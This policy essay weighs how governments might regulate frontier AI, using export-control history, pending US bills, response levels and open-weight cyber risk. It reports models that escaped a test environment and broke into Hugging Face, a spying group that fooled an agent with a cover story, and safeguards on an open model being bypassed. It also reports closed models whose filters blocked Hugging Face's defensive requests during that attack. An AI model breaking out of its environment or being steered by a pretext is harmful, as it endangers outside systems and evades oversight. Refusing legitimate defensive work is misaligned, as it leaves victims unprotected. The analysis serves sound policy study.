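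The ties between evaluators and companies are a good reason for the government to license evaluators and make them disclose their interests. But the merits of a waiting period don't depend on who suggested it, so these ties aren't a reason to reject one. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would also fall mainly on the leader, while companies catching up could continue without waiting.

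InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months, and AI Futures Project puts it at about 4 to 8. Two 90-day waits would use up six months of that lead in the worst case, where no other work goes on during the waits.

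AI Futures Project replies that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American discoveries, so Chinese companies would slow down too. It estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, and the United States could speed up again if they came close. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China a better model to steal. Amodei would add tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres. Both sets of estimates come from people who want to slow down. But under either set, it seems the United States could pause for a few months without losing its lead, while a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

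The last objection, from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules for the largest laboratories to protect them, because they can afford the lawyers and will help write the rules. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, and according to Hot Air's summary, officials could block a model only through a defined administrative process. That would give a company grounds for appeal, though perhaps not a quick decision.

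AI Futures Project ranks its own options by the danger of abuse. It thinks the ceiling on risk would be ideal if the government ran it well, but this option also gives officials the most freedom to punish a company they dislike, because nobody could prove that an assessor's risk estimate of 1.2% was biased. A rule that 70% of computing power must serve customers is much cruder, but it applies equally to every company, and an official who wanted to favour one would have to ignore a number that other people could check.

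## How can a rule keep up with the technology?

Legislators who settled on a good limit would still have to bring it into force before the technology changed, and then keep revising it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU then "scrambled" to modify the Act to cover generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Commission couldn't enforce the rules for those models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

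On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. They introduced the part on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes those seven weeks as fast for Congress on any subject. But in September Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and was still hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

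OpenAI moved faster. Between the bill's introduction and early November, it found that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking, slowed the model's development, then released it, and nine weeks later gave customers a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber.

### A limit that rose 27-fold in six years

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on exports of high-performance computers, which can help a state design nuclear weapons or break codes. From the early 1990s, officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processing unit, the rating was

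TP = R × (1/3 + W/96),

where R is the most operations (in millions) that the unit could complete in a second and W is the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds of one. Officials then added up the units in a machine, with discounts for the way they were connected.

In 1991 a computer counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. By 1994 the government had raised the figure to 1,500. In October 1995 President Bill Clinton announced separate limits for four groups of countries. Close allies could buy almost anything and embargoed states almost nothing. Most of the argument concerned a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. White House announcements and Commerce Department rules give these successive limits, above which an exporter needed an individual licence to sell to that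 group:

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Congress had tried to slow these increases. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify the government before selling these countries any computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that figure, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days.

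By the autumn of 1999 Apple was selling a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Clinton had announced a higher threshold in July, but the waiting period delayed it until January 2000. Within weeks of its taking effect, he announced another increase. Congress later cut the waiting period to 60 days.

Frequent increases kept the limit roughly current, but they couldn't fix the problems with measuring computers in MTOPS. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found the system ineffective because a buyer could link many computers that were each below the limit. It also found that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to rate computers. A computer's theoretical maximum speed is a poor guide to how quickly it can move data between its processors and memory, which often decides how useful it is. A year later, President George W. Bush more than doubled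 the limit but still set it in MTOPS.

The Commerce Department replaced the measure in April 2006, more than five years after the auditors' finding. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counted only 64-bit floating-point operations and gave more weight to the specialised processors in some supercomputers. Congress had written its notification law in MTOPS, so officials could raise the threshold far more easily than replace the unit. Bommasani and colleagues' advice to provide for replacing a measure, as well as updating its value, would have helped.

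Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and colleagues, who studied the controls for the government in the mid-1990s, found that a limit has to lie above the performance of computers that a government can't realistically control and below the performance that important military work requires. If ordinary computers become powerful enough for that work, no limit meets both conditions, however often officials revise it. A limit on AI would fail in the same way once freely available models could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

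### Chips built to fit the rule

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to restrict AI chips, mainly to hold back China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so officials were again counting theoretical operations and adjusting for word length. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16).

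About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It then made a Chinese version of its next chip, the H100. This version, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was legal because its connections were slower. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

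The department took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the connection speed from the test and added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers couldn't get round the limit with large numbers of small chips. A score of 2,400 could now be enough to restrict a chip, depending on its density. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with a score of 2,368.

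The revision had some effect, because the H20 had less than a sixth of the H800's processing power and was much worse for training. But the rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20 had faster memory than the standard H100, which made the H20 good at running finished models. Running models mattered more once they reasoned at length before answering. The government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and it reversed that decision in July.

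Nvidia followed the published rules throughout. A company selling to a market with a numerical limit will build the best product the limit allows, and its engineers can usually do so faster than officials can amend the limit.

By late 2025 politics had become a bigger problem than engineering. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration agreed that December to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. That chip has about the same processing score as the H800. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of them by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s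 to China.

The department also took until 16 November 2026 to issue an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Renting had let them use the chips without importing them.

### Who should be able to change a rule?

Putting a number in a statute gives companies the most certainty. It also makes it hard for officials to do a company a quiet favour, because changing the number normally takes a vote in both houses and the president's signature. This is why the chip scandal has made statutes more attractive. One bill that Lau and colleagues describe, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, and the Commerce Department could no longer license exceptions. But if Congress defined "most advanced" with a fixed number, ordinary products would sooner or later exceed it,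 as the Power Mac once exceeded an export limit.

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends regulatory definitions that agency officials can update more quickly and reliably than legislators can update a statute. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this capacity before they know which rules they will need, and that doing so would cost taxpayers some money but barely burden companies. That's sensible, but an agency that can tighten a limit in a month can usually loosen it just as quickly. Requiring officials to publish their reasons helps only if somebody examines them. In 2002 Congress's auditors reviewed the increase to 190,000 MTOPS and found that the government needed a more thorough analysis to justify it, but the limit stayed where it was.

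If the threshold adjusted automatically, there would be nobody to lobby over changes to it. A law could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a definition like this would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But the size of the largest run is often a company secret. And if one developer raised the record from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^27, the threshold would jump from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. Its rivals could then train models just as dangerous as last year's without being covered.

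Legislators could instead write a broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe, and let officials or courts apply it case by case. Such a standard lasts because it doesn't mention any technology. In a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued that "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work. He prefers competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The drawback of a broad standard is that a developer may not learn what it requires until after spending billions on a model. That uncertainty will probably lead cautious companies to take more precautions than necessary and bold ones to take too few.

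The government has already tried judging individual models, without a law designed for it. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The administration lifted the controls around the beginning of July 2026, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a "standoff". No new statute could have stopped those models so quickly. But without a published threshold, Anthropic could not know in advance what would get its models shut down or how it could get them restored.

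Licensing shifts the burden of delay from the public to the company, because a new model can't be released until officials approve it. Under an ordinary rule, the model can reach the public while officials are still working out whether the rule covers it. Officials can also adapt the licence conditions to each model, so the system stays useful as the technology changes. The drawback is that the company's revenue depends on a few people's approval, which gives them a great deal of power and gives the company a strong reason to court them. A shortage of staff would also create pressure to approve models without reviewing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed gate run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, saying the gate would bind only "in proportion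 to CAISI's capacity".

Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date, so that they have to revisit it. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act overrode state laws on catastrophic risk with no expiry date, and the advocacy group ARI complained about the omission. Expiry suits a provision that might do harm if it lasted, but it's risky for a safety rule, since a company that dislikes the rule can wait for it to lapse.

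An expiry date may fail to force regular review, as happened with the computer limits. The statute behind them lapsed in August 1994. Apart from one short revival of the statute, presidents kept export controls running under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. The controls survived, but with much less regular review.

### Three bills before Congress

Three federal proposals had taken shape by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They leave very different amounts to the regulator:

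| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard for a model | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
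| Status on 4 December | Republican co-author hasn't joined the new version | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |

The July version of FRONTIER shows why it can matter whether officials may raise a threshold, lower it, or both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce could "increase" the computation, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. It mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds would keep the law from covering too many companies as training runs grew, but it wouldn't bring in a small developer that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

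The same version gave the under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, covering companies' safety plans, the licensing of outside assessors, and how much a model or safety plan had to change to count as modified. Six months is quick for a federal rule. Assessors would then have to set up, get licences and hire people who understand frontier models, and ARI expected the market for assessors to take years to develop.

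The power to block a model was also narrow. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The July text, included in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophe much as California does. Officials could probably use this power against a model that was breaking into power stations. It's less clear that they could use it against a model that had only shown the ability to do so in a test, because the company would say that no catastrophe was imminent. ARI objected that developers would still make ordinary decisions to release dangerous models.

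MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model, which avoids the argument about imminence. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But a release licence doesn't by itself control what a company does with the model internally before release, and the break-ins of July 2026 happened during that period.

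SAFE covers that period, since its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could therefore introduce something like the pacing rules Amodei wants and change them as it learned, without another vote in Congress. Of the three, SAFE gives the regulator the most room to keep up, though CAISI would still have to find a measure of growth that could withstand a company's legal challenge.

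SAFE's main weakness is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. OpenAI's two Critical models came nine weeks apart, and at that pace eight more could appear before the duties began. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a computing threshold set on the day the law passed would be about five times too lenient by then (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2).

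The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, which would fill part of the gap. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But if the evaluators weren't yet inside the companies, the secretary would probably have to learn about the danger from the developer or a victim. Some duties could start sooner. A company that already tests its models could hand over the results within a month, even if the government needed longer to write standards for them.

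All three proposals also depend on officials wanting to use their powers. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. A law could reduce this dependence by requiring the secretary to act on certain findings or publicly explain the decision not to.

None of the three has passed either chamber. LegiScan records that the original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. All bills die when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would still take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

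### Levels of response

The Chinese researcher Liu Chong argues that no single threshold can last, and that levels of response should replace an abstract red line. Officials would then spend less time deciding whether a model had crossed *the* line and more on what to do at each stage. A simple version, which is only an illustration and not Liu's own scheme, might have four levels:

| Level | What is known | Response |
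|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests show no dangerous ability | Regular reports |
| 2 | Testers can't rule out a dangerous ability | More tests, tighter security, notice to the government |
| 3 | Testers confirm the ability | Use only by vetted staff and customers |
| 4 | Safeguards fail, or the model attacks someone | Stop training and use until an outside assessor agrees to a restart |

Astra would have reached level 2 in early August 2026 and level 3 by 1 September, when OpenAI concluded that it met the Critical threshold. Its broad release two days later would have broken the rule, unless the government had agreed that OpenAI's safeguards justified an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, which went only to vetted customers, might have complied.

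These levels could outlast any particular test. Once models could answer every question on a biology exam correctly, testers could replace the exam without rewriting the law. Officials could also use several kinds of evidence, such as a large training run, a worrying test result or a break-in, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by staying just under one threshold.

The obvious objection is that flexible levels are easier to evade. A company would argue for level 2 whenever its model belonged at level 3, and officials who feared a fight could agree without anyone noticing a clear breach. The American terrorism warning scale is a discouraging precedent. It had five colour-coded levels, but from 2002 to 2011 the national warning never fell to either of the lowest two. Officials would have been blamed for an attack after they lowered the warning, so they kept it high. With AI, officials would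 often be under pressure to keep the level low instead, because raising it would immediately cost a powerful company money, while any harm avoided would be invisible.

However, Nvidia's chips show that a sharp line is easy to get round too. Having several levels can weaken the incentive to do so. Suppose that crossing a single line brings duties costing $300 million. A company just below it will pay up to that much to stay there. If the same duties arrive in three steps of $100 million, the company saves only a third as much by avoiding any one of them, though it now has three steps to dispute.

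So the objection is strongest where the level depends on somebody's judgement. A law could tie some levels to events that are hard to dispute. For example, a model that broke into an outside system without authorisation would go straight to level 4, whatever the company or the secretary thought about its intentions. Officials could raise a level at once on weaker evidence, but could lower it only after an outside assessor had published reasons. This would sometimes keep a harmless model off the market for weeks, and companies could fairly complain. A deadline for the assessor's decision would limit the delay, as long as a missed deadline didn't automatically release the model.

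The top level also depends on somebody being able to stop the model. In July, Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, including by cutting off users. A developer can do that while the model runs on its own servers, but it can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

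## What can a rule reach once AI is widely deployed?

A dangerous ability can leave the company that developed it in several ways, and each one changes whom a law can usefully bind.

| Where the ability is | Whom a rule can bind | What somebody can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer can stop the model, but not reverse a break-in |
| Paid access | The developer and its customers | The developer can ban a user, add safeguards or withdraw the model |
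| An open model on a rented cloud service | The cloud company | It can cut off a customer, who may go elsewhere |
| Downloaded weights | The developer before publication, then each user | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Fine-tuned copies (models that someone has trained further) | Whoever alters or shares them | A website can remove its copy, but private ones remain |
| Distillation | The account holder who collects the outputs | The developer can close the account, but the new model keeps what it learned |
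| Theft | The developer, through security duties | The developer can change its passwords, but the thief keeps the weights |
| Agents working across organisations | The developer, each operator and each connected service | Operators can revoke permissions, but not always payments or deletions |

An ability doesn't have to pass through these stages in order. A thief can copy a model before its developer starts selling access to it, and an agent can get into another company's systems while its developer is still testing it.

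### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that OpenAI was running several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed it had isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems that run Hugging Face's service.

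A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover a model still in testing. It wouldn't have helped much with a released model either, because a reviewer would have examined the version customers get, with its safeguards on.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about models "going rogue". In their view, the models followed their instructions, and people made the mistakes by lowering the safeguards and not isolating the environment properly. This view helps in writing a rule, because an inspector can check whether outside engineers tried to get out of a test environment before anyone switched off the safeguards, whereas nobody can inspect a model's motives. It is less reassuring about the models, because a system that reaches its goal by a route its operators never considered will find gaps in the next environment too. A rule for internal testing should therefore assume that isolation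 sometimes fails. It could require the developer to monitor traffic leaving the test, keep a working way to stop the test, and quickly warn any victims, including those abroad.

### Following the ability out of the company

A developer that sells access to its model keeps a good deal of control over it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, in which Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had passed the work off to the agent as defensive security testing. Some intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stepped in, but if the group had been running downloaded weights, no company would have been in a position to notice.

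Governments can also use the developer's control, though so far they have done so crudely. An American order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so in June 2026 it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes the opportunity this gave Chinese developers. One of them, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 that same month.

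Once weights are public, the main remaining point of control is hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for running it. Most users will therefore rent the model from a cloud company, and a law can require that company to check its customers and watch for attacks. This won't stop a state with its own data centres, and it won't last, because smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

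Licences are a weaker control. Alibaba, for example, limits commercial use of its largest Qwen model, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* explains. Developers who accuse rivals of distilling their models face the same uncertainty, so they usually allege a breach of their terms of service. That claim may succeed against the account holder, but it doesn't help against the thousands of people who later download the distilled model.

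Agents raise a different problem, since no single organisation sees everything they do. Suppose a travel agency's agent, which books through a hotel's agent and pays through a bank, books the same room 500 times. The agency, the hotel, the bank and the model's developer could each have prevented part of the loss. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls the model, the interfaces, the permissions and the application. The agency would then have to cap its agent's spending, and the developer would have to fix a fault that appeared in every customer's agent. This approach seems right, but few governments are ready for it. Of the 24 countries in the conference's assessment, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions or for governing open models.

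### How quickly others catch up

Cheaper computation lets more companies match existing models and lets the leaders build more capable ones. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective training as it did the year before. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6.6 million in two years, which many more companies could afford. By then, a leader that still spent $1 billion per model would get training that would cost $15 billion today. New abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few rich companies and then spread to many others. A rule for those few companies can govern a new danger in its first months, but probably not in the years that follow.

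According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model in early December 2026. Raschka takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

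For cybersecurity, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, give a lag about twice as long. They used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and the best open model on it in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. So the two estimates concern different skills, different models and different dates. Closed models had also improved unusually fast at hacking that spring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

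But open models don't always lag further in hacking than in other skills. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about level with a December 2025 model overall and with a February 2026 model in cybersecurity, so its lag in hacking was two months shorter. The measured lag also depends on the test. In Z.ai's own results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat leading closed models at finding known flaws but trailed two of them at building exploits.

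Raschka's method also leaves out models that companies don't release publicly. If Anthropic restricts its best hacking model to a few partners, the method understates how far open models trail the frontier. The gap may also widen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation and Chinese companies are finding advanced chips harder to rent.

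### What a head start buys

Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital computers. Hospitals, working at a steady rate, need nine months to fix all the affected computers, and an equally capable open model will appear in six months.

If the developer sells its model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start together, and the average hospital is exposed for 4.5 months. If a rule delays the release by six months but nobody gives the defenders access in the meantime, the hospitals don't know what to fix, and every flaw is still there when the open model comes out. The average exposure is again 4.5 months, starting half a year later.

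The result is very different if hospitals' suppliers can use the model from the first day. By the time attackers get the open model, two thirds of the hospitals are safe, and the rest remain exposed for another month and a half on average. If T is the repair time and L is the defenders' head start, the average exposure is (T − L)²/2T, as long as L is no longer than T:

| Head start | Average exposure per hospital |
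|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months |
| Two weeks | 4.0 months |
| Three months | 2.0 months |
| Six months | 0.5 months |

So six months of protection can help a great deal even when repairs take nine months, but only if the repairs start during those six months.

In practice, some hospitals may never install the fix. If a fifth don't, 47% are still exposed when the open model arrives, and 20% stay exposed indefinitely. An extortion gang that doesn't care which hospital it hits needs only one of them. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. It used them to build working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

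#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this kind of staged access on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview but didn't put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

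That number may include flaws the partners would have found anyway. A better estimate comes from a study summarised in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. It compared 13 large American companies in the programme with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain was only about 40%, however, when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China.

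The smaller figure is probably fairer, since its comparison companies resemble the partners more closely. But Anthropic chose the partners, and it may have chosen companies that were about to look harder for flaws. Some independent researchers also switched from hunting for flaws in the partners' software to hunting in other companies' products, which would bias the result in the other direction by raising the comparison group's count. The study also counts disclosures rather than repairs, and it gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that could close a hospital.

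Critics doubted from early on that the restriction could achieve much, but Uren (2026) was premature in arguing this in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. In one test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code an attacker chose, while the best closed models did so about 20 times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

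By late September Uren's argument was much stronger. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived, and named GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published around the end of August. By their account, Glasswing gave its partners a head start of nearly five months. Partners given access to the next restricted models may get a shorter one. Mediafax also describes a simulated attack on company networks, run by the testing firm Vals, in which a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

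Anthropic also decided alone who would get the head start. Its 13 partners in the study included Apple, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. A small company whose software runs in thousands of clinics had no right to apply and nobody to appeal to. A law could set public criteria, such as how many people depend on the software and how quickly its maker can distribute a fix, and require developers to include volunteers who maintain widely used free software. This would give officials some control over a valuable commercial benefit, and companies would lobby for places on the list. But companies already have an incentive to lobby, and Anthropic doesn't have to explain its choices to anyone.

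### Rules on use, customer checks and stronger defences

A law can also target what people do with a model. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever model the attacker used, and a law against it doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. Such laws work well on people who intend to obey them. If a law required a pharmacist to approve every prescription an AI system changed, most hospitals would comply. Such laws do much less to stop attackers who are anonymous or live abroad. According to Axios, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, and the attacker is unlikely to fear prosecution there.

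A developer or cloud company could verify who its customers are and why they want a model with strong hacking skills before giving them access. This would deter casual criminals and leave records for the police. But the group behind the 2025 spying campaign fooled the model with a cover story, and a state can also set up a respectable-looking security company. Strict checks would also exclude honest researchers who work alone. So it makes sense to require them only for the most dangerous abilities, from both developers and cloud companies that rent out large open models.

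The broadest alternative is to make society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities will. They want institutions to reform accordingly.

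The hospital example supports them. If hospitals could make their repairs in six months instead of nine, a six-month head start would eliminate the exposure. Even with no head start, the average exposure would fall from 4.5 months to 3. Faster repairs protect against every attacker, including one using a stolen model or one from a country that has signed no agreement. Much of the repair work is also ordinary. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses like unpatched systems and default passwords.

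However, the argument about slow organisations also applies to defence. A hospital may take months to approve and install an update, while a criminal group can try a new model the day it appears. The hospital also pays for the extra security, although it had no part in creating the danger. Resilience also varies a lot by type of harm. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but nobody can protect people from a newly released virus that quickly. Limits on developers are therefore most valuable where defence is slowest. Elsewhere, they mainly give defenders time to fix weaknesses, and governments waste that time if they don't fund the work.

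### The dispute over open models

Some people would go further and stop developers from publishing the weights of very capable models. Open models have advantages, several of which AISI lists. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study its internal workings. Users also keep access in a shutdown like the one in June, because no foreign government can switch off a model they have downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one of several safeguards for countries without a frontier developer.

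When Hugging Face was under attack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safety filters blocked the requests, according to @IT. It defended itself with one of Z.ai's open GLM models instead. In a story by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and developers of free software should have advanced defensive tools too. Closed developers could solve this by approving defenders in advance, but a company that hasn't been approved when it discovers an intrusion can't wait for its application to be processed.

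The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic ran these tests and competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so the results deserve some suspicion. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models, and anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away.

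The two sides' real disagreement is over how much damage follows. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally favours them, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. "Black October", a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He adds that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one step in an attack.

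The rise in reported flaws in October didn't settle the matter, because it can mean that attackers have better tools, that defenders do, or both. A count of damaging attacks that depended on an open model would be better evidence, but investigators will struggle to produce one because nobody keeps central records of what people do with downloaded weights.

The obvious compromise is to delay publication, which Z.ai has tried. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights two weeks later. In the hospital example, a two-week delay removes only about a tenth of the exposure. A rule could require a delay of several months for an open model that adds a dangerous new ability, and no delay for one that only matches what people can already download. It could forbid publishing a model that helps people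 make a pathogen, since that threat has no quick repair. Defenders of open models reply that making a biological weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software. That makes the danger less likely, but a mistaken release would still be permanent.

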